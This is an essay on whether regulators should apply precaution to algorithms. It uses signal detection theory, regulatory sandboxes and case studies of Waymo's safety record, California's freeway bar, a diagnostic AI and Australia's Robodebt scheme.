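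The second condition makes the fraud classifier harder to judge. Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. An agency might well say this about leaving a family without money for food, if the only gain were recovered public funds. But a better classifier could also spare innocent people from investigation, and might prevent some of the existing system's wrongful stops. Those gains are of the same kind as the harm, so the agency cannot dismiss them as unimportant.

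The agency can also change which of Gardiner's conditions hold. If it stops payments only after an officer has checked the case and the family has had a chance to respond, the worst outcome may become tolerable, and the argument for maximin weakens. Local testing weakens it further by supplying probabilities. The agency can therefore use the conditions to identify what to fix before deployment, even when they do not settle whether to deploy.

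Some philosophers doubt that these conditions capture what precaution is. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak disputes the importance of missing probabilities. Buchak thinks risk avoidance is a better basis for precaution, which means giving extra weight to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are known. This fits the fraud classifier well. If testing showed that it would wrongly stop payments to exactly 2% of families, the agency would know the probability and still have reason to be careful.

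### Precaution and innovation in one model

Opponents of precaution often appeal to an "innovation principle", which European industry groups have promoted since 2013. Under its weak form, regulators should assess how their rules affect innovation, while under its strongest form they should permit new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. The strongest form is roughly the reverse of the super-strong precautionary principle, so no regulator could follow both.

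The weak forms are compatible. One way to combine them is signal detection theory, a method for deciding when noisy evidence is strong enough to act on. Suppose a regulator tests a system and gets a score, with higher scores suggesting more danger. Scores for safe systems follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful systems follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation but a higher average, d′. This average is called discriminability because it measures how well the scores separate harmful systems from safe ones. A random harmful system scores higher than a random safe one 76% of the time at d′ = 1 and 98% of the time at d′ = 3.

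The regulator restricts the system if its score is above a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on R, the ratio of the two expected costs of error:

R = (chance of safe × cost of needless restriction) / (chance of harmful × cost of missed harm).

Each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. The cut-off that minimises the total expected cost is

d′/2 + ln(R)/d′.

In the agency's example, rejecting a harmless tool loses 10 and deploying a harmful one loses 100. If the tool is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, R is 0.1. If the chance of harm is only 1%, R is about 10. When R is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the cut-off falls and the regulator restricts systems on weaker evidence.

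The second and third columns of the table use R = 0.1. With d′ = 1, the cut-off is 0.5 − 2.3 = −1.8, and 96% of safe systems exceed it. With d′ = 3, the cut-off is 1.5 − 0.77 = 0.73, and only 23% exceed it.

| Discriminability (d′) | Safe systems restricted | Harmful systems restricted | How many times larger the expected cost of missed harm must be for a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 4 |
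| 1 | 96% | 99.7% | 23 |
| 2 | 56% | 98.4% | 1,500 |
| 3 | 23% | 98.8% | 250,000 |

A cautious regulator here restricts nearly all harmful systems even without better evidence, so better evidence mainly helps it avoid restricting safe ones. A company that believes its product is safe therefore has good reason to want better tests.

The last column concerns the model's traffic lights. A red light means that the best cut-off is so low that almost any test result would lead to restriction. Waiting for the result is then pointless, which matches the weak precautionary principle's rule against postponing measures. A green light means that the cut-off is so high that almost any result would lead to approval, and the weak innovation principle applies. Amber covers the cases in between, where the result could change the decision and the regulator should wait and monitor.

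The boundary between amber and red depends on how much chance of a surprise the regulator tolerates. In the table, red begins where fewer than about 4 in 1,000 safe systems would escape restriction. By that standard, R = 0.1 is red at d′ = 0.5 but amber at d′ = 1, where 96% of safe systems would fail the test and 4% would escape restriction.

The model also shows why a precautionary principle might be needed. Scientists conventionally accept a 5% chance of claiming an effect that does not exist, whatever the stakes. At d′ = 1, a regulator who copied that convention would let 74% of harmful systems through. The 5% standard would minimise expected costs at that level of evidence only if R were about 3. On this view, the precautionary principle corrects for a standard of proof that scientists designed for other purposes, and regulators who combined probabilities with costs from the start would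 not need it.

The model also accounts for Sunstein's objection. If a precaution causes harm of its own, R rises and a red light becomes less likely. Calculating R therefore requires specifying the precaution first, because a needless ban does far more harm than a needless warning label. When several precautions would each justify a red light, the regulator compares their overall costs and benefits and picks the best.

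### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, often with relief from some rules. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the first in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted the idea by the early 2020s. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes two purposes for these sandboxes, bringing innovations to market faster and reducing regulatory risk under supervision.

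Signal detection theory shows how one scheme can serve both purposes. Limiting the trial's length and scale reduces the damage from missed harm, and the trial produces evidence that raises d′. In the agency's example, a pilot loses 8 if the tool is harmful and gains 2 if it is harmless. With an even chance of harm, R is 0.25 for the pilot and 0.1 for full deployment. If d′ is 0.5, full deployment gets a red light and the pilot narrowly gets an amber one. The agency can then run the pilot and use the results to decide about full deployment.

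A sandbox's limits can change as evidence arrives. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) uses a different formal model to argue that a regulator should widen or narrow them only when its own belief about the product's safety changes. If that is right, pressure from a company is not a good reason to admit more users.

Sandboxes suit products with a known use. Britain's medicines regulator launched AI Airlock in May 2024 to test AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. Because each device has a known use, the regulator can list its likely errors and ask doctors how serious they are. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose language model, which people may use for homework, fraud or thousands of other things. A regulator could test a hospital's use of that model in a sandbox, but the results would not settle whether the model itself is safe to release.

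A sandbox also exposes some people to harm to protect others. Existing schemes mostly leave participating firms to compensate anyone harmed, and a small firm may be unable to pay. A welfare agency that tests a fraud detector on real claimants should therefore arrange compensation before the test starts.

### What the model leaves out

People who disagree about the expected losses from wrong decisions will get different cut-offs from the same formula. A vendor and a claimants' group may both accept d′ = 1 but disagree about whether R is 10 or 0.1. The vendor would then restrict about 4% of harmful systems and the claimants' group nearly all of them. This gap shrinks as the evidence improves and grows as people trust it less. If they do not believe the tests at all, d′ is zero for them, so everyone with R even slightly below 1 wants a ban and everyone with R even slightly above 1 wants approval,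 whatever the tests find.

The model also requires finite costs. Some people hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade for any amount of something else. Someone who thinks no saving could justify wrongly cutting off a family in effect sets the cost of missed harm at infinity. R is then zero, and only certainty could justify approval. If someone else treats innovation as a protected value, the two principles conflict again. The same disagreement, in another form, lies behind Peterson's theorem, and signal detection theory avoids it only by assuming that everyone accepts trade-offs.

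Harms that nobody has thought of are missing from both the costs and the probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, offer a way to include them. They give each state of the world a weight from 0 to 1, its "degree of membership", whereas standard decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible. They also add a leftover state for everything not on the list. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. Nobody can know how good or bad the leftover state would be, so the decision-maker sets limits on its value.

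Three decision rules were tested against properties that a reasonable rule should have, such as ignoring states with zero weight. Weighted versions of expected value and minimax regret passed every test, but weighted maximin often failed. For example, when every outcome has a positive value, multiplying the value of an impossible state by zero makes that state the worst case for every option, so maximin can no longer tell the options apart. Minimax regret avoids this problem because regrets are never negative, so a regret of zero cannot exceed the others.

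The agency can use weighted minimax regret to allow for surprises. Without a leftover state, it ran the pilot, whose largest regret was 8, compared with 10 for rejecting the tool. Suppose something unforeseen could make the pilot lose up to 60, and could not make it better than rejecting. If the leftover state has a weight of 0.1, the pilot's weighted regret in that state is 6, and the pilot is still the best choice. If the weight is 0.2, the weighted regret is 12, and the agency should reject the tool. The advice changes at a weight of one sixth, and the agency cannot determine by testing the tool whether the right weight is above or below that.

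## Do the costs of waiting outweigh the risks of using an algorithm?

A formula that balances needless restriction against missed harm is useful only if someone has counted both. Opponents of precaution think regulators undercount needless restriction, because nobody can identify the people who would have gained from a product that never appeared. Supporters think companies undercount missed harm, because people often cannot tell that an algorithm has hurt them. Driverless cars are a good test of the first claim, and Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, is a good test of the second.

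### The case against precaution

In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argue that most innovations do good and pose modest, reversible risks. They conclude that governments should let companies go ahead and, if specific problems occur, should address them with narrow rules. They make an exception for technologies such as nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic.

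Castro and McLaughlin's ten costs of precaution include slower development, higher prices, lower quality and weaker national competitiveness. Quality can fall if the law requires a company to explain every decision, because the company may switch to a simpler model that uses fewer variables and makes more mistakes. Rules can also outlast the conditions that justified them. In 2013 Washington, D.C. required a licensed driver in the front seat of every autonomous vehicle. Castro and McLaughlin concede that this might have been reasonable for the technology of the time, but once a car no longer needs a driver, the rule stops people who can't drive because of a disability from travelling in it alone.

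Castro and McLaughlin also want governments to hold AI and people to the same standard. The campaign group Access Now had warned that a facial recognition system with 99.9% accuracy would misidentify 76,000 of the 76 million people who arrive in the United States in a year. Castro and McLaughlin responded by asking how many travellers human officers misidentify. That is the right question, but neither side answered it. The software would halve the number of errors if officers misidentify 0.2% of travellers, but increase it fivefold if they misidentify 0.02%.

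Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies unless there is a strong reason to stop them. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he argues that designers discover many faults only when people use a product, so banning its use until those faults are known prevents anyone from finding them. Precautionary rules may also target harms that never happen and miss the ones that do. Thierer would rely more on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

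Thierer would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or "directly threatening to life and limb". Autonomous weapons qualify, and some police profiling may too. This exception is broad if read literally, because a driverless car or a diagnostic program can also threaten life and limb.

Bronwyn Howell objects to general rules for AI. According to AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), regulators developed their risk frameworks for older models that analyse large data sets, and these frameworks do not suit models that generate text. Howell would regulate particular applications case by case. Case-by-case regulation, like a sandbox, suits a tool with a known use better than a language model that hundreds of companies build on. A fault in the model can appear in all their products at once, and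 the regulator of any one industry may be unable to fix it.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) goes further and argues that new technology rarely needs new law. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The victim may be unable to prove which part of the software was at fault, but courts have dealt with similar problems before. They can presume carelessness when that kind of accident normally happens only through carelessness, or hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. Dickinson also warns that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies struggle to update their rules.

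### The case for precaution

Maciej Kuziemski, a policy fellow at the European University Institute, argued in the Gulf Times that AI policy cannot wait for reliable evidence. Forecasts of the jobs AI would destroy ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. Kuziemski also pointed out that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that there is no harm.

Kuziemski proposes that governments shift responsibility to the creators of algorithms and require them to explain automated decisions, which would give companies a reason to build systems they can explain. Kuziemski also wants governments to use precaution to open up a debate that corporate interests dominate and that pays little attention to poorer countries. The demand for explanations can be both the cost that Castro and McLaughlin see and the source of information that Kuziemski sees, since a bank that must explain its refusals may lose some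 accuracy but discover errors it would otherwise have missed.

The two camps also argue about tone. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir complain that some policymakers in Britain and the United States present regulatory precaution as hostility to technology. Kuziemski's proposals do not fit that description, because they concern who must produce evidence and who takes part in the decision.

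Supporters of precaution can also argue that software repeats an error on a larger scale than a person does. A loan officer who wrongly distrusts applicants with foreign bank accounts might turn away ten good borrowers a year. Software with the same fault, used in a thousand branches, would turn away ten thousand, who could not get a different answer at another branch and would not know why they had been refused. However, an engineer can correct the software everywhere in one update, whereas a bank would have to retrain a thousand officers. Somebody must first notice the error and have a reason to fix it.

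### 270 million driverless miles

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published figures that bear directly on the cost of waiting. Its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury. The published differences and percentages imply roughly these totals:

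| Type of crash | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

That is about 3.1 fewer injury crashes for every million miles. The fleet drove about 100 million of its miles in the first half of 2026. If a regulator had stopped it for those six months and average drivers had covered the same distance, there would have been about 310 more injury crashes. The true number would probably be lower, because some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. Even so, the loss is large enough to measure, and it is the kind that Castro and McLaughlin say regulators overlook.

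The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has provided an independent check on Waymo's analysis of its own cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

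The comparison took a lot of work because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers read the companies' reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. Other companies did not publish their mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

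*Rise of the machines* also tested the common worry that a cautious self-driving car will brake too readily and make others run into it. According to its abstract, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit cars with human drivers.

### What the averages leave out

The benefit varied between cities. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although Waymo had driven too little there for the figure to be reliable. A regulator in a new city, with different weather or roads, cannot assume the overall figure will apply.

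Waymo's driving record is also still too short to compare its deaths with those of human drivers. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would have been involved in roughly three deaths over the total distance Waymo has driven, and a difference of one death could easily be luck.

Waymo's record from past miles may not describe its current cars either, says Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so part of the record belongs to versions that are no longer on the road.

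An average can also hide a serious fault in unusual conditions. Suppose a car has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary traffic but 70 near roadworks, where it drives one mile in every thousand. Its overall rate is only about 0.77, still 80% below the 3.8 implied for average drivers.

### California's freeway bar

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, mainly because of incidents at roadworks. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars entered an active construction closure on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. There were no collisions or injuries in the construction zone, but the department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars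 had kept entering construction zones, where workers are present.

Barring the cars from freeways is consistent with Waymo's safety record. The company's benchmark is the human crash rate on surface streets, so its figures do not show how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways. The department also had evidence that an earlier remedy had failed. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective measures, but the cars entered construction zones again after freeway rides resumed in late July.

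The department acted before anyone was hurt, so the measure was precautionary, but it was also a narrow response to a specific problem, as Castro and McLaughlin recommend. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week, and the restriction ends when the company shows it has an effective fix. Waymo itself paused driverless freeway rides in other states, though Sataua reports that it continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A statewide ban on all its cars would have been much harder to defend, because it would have given up a measured benefit on ordinary streets to prevent a danger on freeways.

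### How much better than a person?

Castro and McLaughlin would allow driverless cars once they are safer than human drivers. Reimer accepts the human driver as a starting point but thinks an expanding service has to be "magnitudes safer". Part of the disagreement is about which human driver to compare the cars with. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a passenger who would otherwise have hired a sober professional gains less from a driverless car than a comparison with the average suggests.

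Dickinson describes a standard from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis that would get stricter over time. Under it, an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and machines doing the task. If the weights are shares of miles driven and the crash rates come from the IIHS study, the average is about 4.0 crashes per million miles when machines drive 1% of miles, so a new self-driving car with 2 crashes per million miles passes. When machines drive 90% of miles, the average falls to about 1.6 and the same car fails. The standard avoids delaying a useful product in its early years, and later stops a manufacturer from justifying a mediocre one by comparing it with drunk drivers.

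Matching the human average is still not enough if the machine's mistakes harm different people. A car that halved total crashes but hit more cyclists would give cyclists good reason to object. Waymo's figures, which show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, are reassuring on one version of this concern.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

In medicine, waiting may do more harm, but the harm is harder to establish. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that month. The company's MAI-DxO system and general physicians worked through simulated cases, and both could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases,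 the figures were 80% and 47%.

If the second result carried over to hospitals, the system would correctly diagnose 330 more patients in every 1,000, and a delay of even a few months would do serious harm. But simulated patients cannot give confused accounts of their symptoms, refuse tests or get worse while waiting for results. The comparison also measured diagnoses rather than recovery, which is what patients care about. It does not show how well doctors would use the system's advice, and some doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with a language model than the model did alone.

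The results strongly support starting a clinical trial soon, but give weaker support for letting the system diagnose patients by itself. If doctors stay in charge, as radiologists did in the Swedish breast screening trial, a hospital can use the system to help some patients while it gathers evidence.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. Unless the person supplied better evidence, the scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income in each one.

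Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to every payment.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
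| Income per fortnight while claiming | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but people who move in and out of work seldom have steady pay, and they are the most likely to claim benefits for part of a year. The missing information was easy to identify, since payslips would have settled Mia's case. Officials had previously done much of that checking themselves, but the scheme left it to the people accused, some of whom had to find payslips several years old. This was the reverse of Kuziemski's proposal, because it put the burden of proof on those with the least power to meet it.

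According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

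The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received warnings from the beginning. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law on benefits, but the proposal to cabinet left this out. From 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, which avoided a test in a higher court, and continued to raise debts in other cases. In 2018 an outside law firm also gave unfavourable advice, which the department left in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, while facing a Federal Court challenge.

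Robodebt partly supports Dickinson's argument. The debts were unlawful under existing Australian law, without any AI statute, but the law took more than four years to stop them. Most debts were too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and the department could lose individual cases without changing the scheme. Requiring the department to show that its calculation was lawful and accurate before sending the first notice would have been a small burden by comparison. Officials could have kept checking payslips in the meantime, and most genuine overpayments would still have been recoverable a year later.

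### Why the answers differ

The table compares the four cases on the points that most affect whether to wait.

| | Waymo on city streets | Waymo on freeways | Microsoft's diagnostic system | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison with people** | Measured on real roads | Missing from the published benchmark | Measured in simulated cases | Possible with payslips |
| **Can the harm be undone?** | Often not | Often not | Often not | Money can be refunded |
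| **Who suffers from errors?** | Passengers and other road users | The same, and road workers | Patients | Benefit claimants |
| **Is harm noticed?** | Usually at once | Usually, including some near misses | Sometimes late | Claimants noticed, but officials discounted it |
| **Can a trial supply the evidence?** | Yes, and driving has supplied much of it | Yes, with specialists at the wheel | Yes, with doctors in charge | Yes, using past cases |

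The evidence for continuing was far better for Waymo on city streets than for Robodebt, even though a crash can kill someone and payments on a false debt can be refunded. Ranking the two by reversibility alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. Refunds also did not undo all of Robodebt's harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts.

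It matters just as much whether an organisation has a reason to correct its errors. A crash damages Waymo's car and reputation, and the company must report it to a regulator. Each false debt raised under Robodebt, however, looked like a saving in the Australian government's accounts. A bank that refuses a good borrower falls between these two cases, since it loses a little profit without noticing. The borrower may not notice the error either. Robodebt's victims at least received a demand they knew was wrong, whereas a rejected applicant usually has nothing to dispute. Lawsuits and recalls are therefore a much better safeguard for cars than for lending or hiring.

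A trial can fill this gap only if it measures the right thing. If the Australian government had counted only the debts raised in a pilot, Robodebt would have looked like a success. It could instead have taken 200 past cases for which officials already held payslips and compared the debts calculated from averaged income with those calculated from the payslips. If averaging had been wrong in 40 cases, the estimated error rate would have been 20%, give or take about six percentage points. That estimate would have been precise enough to justify stopping the scheme, and the comparison would have taken a few weeks.
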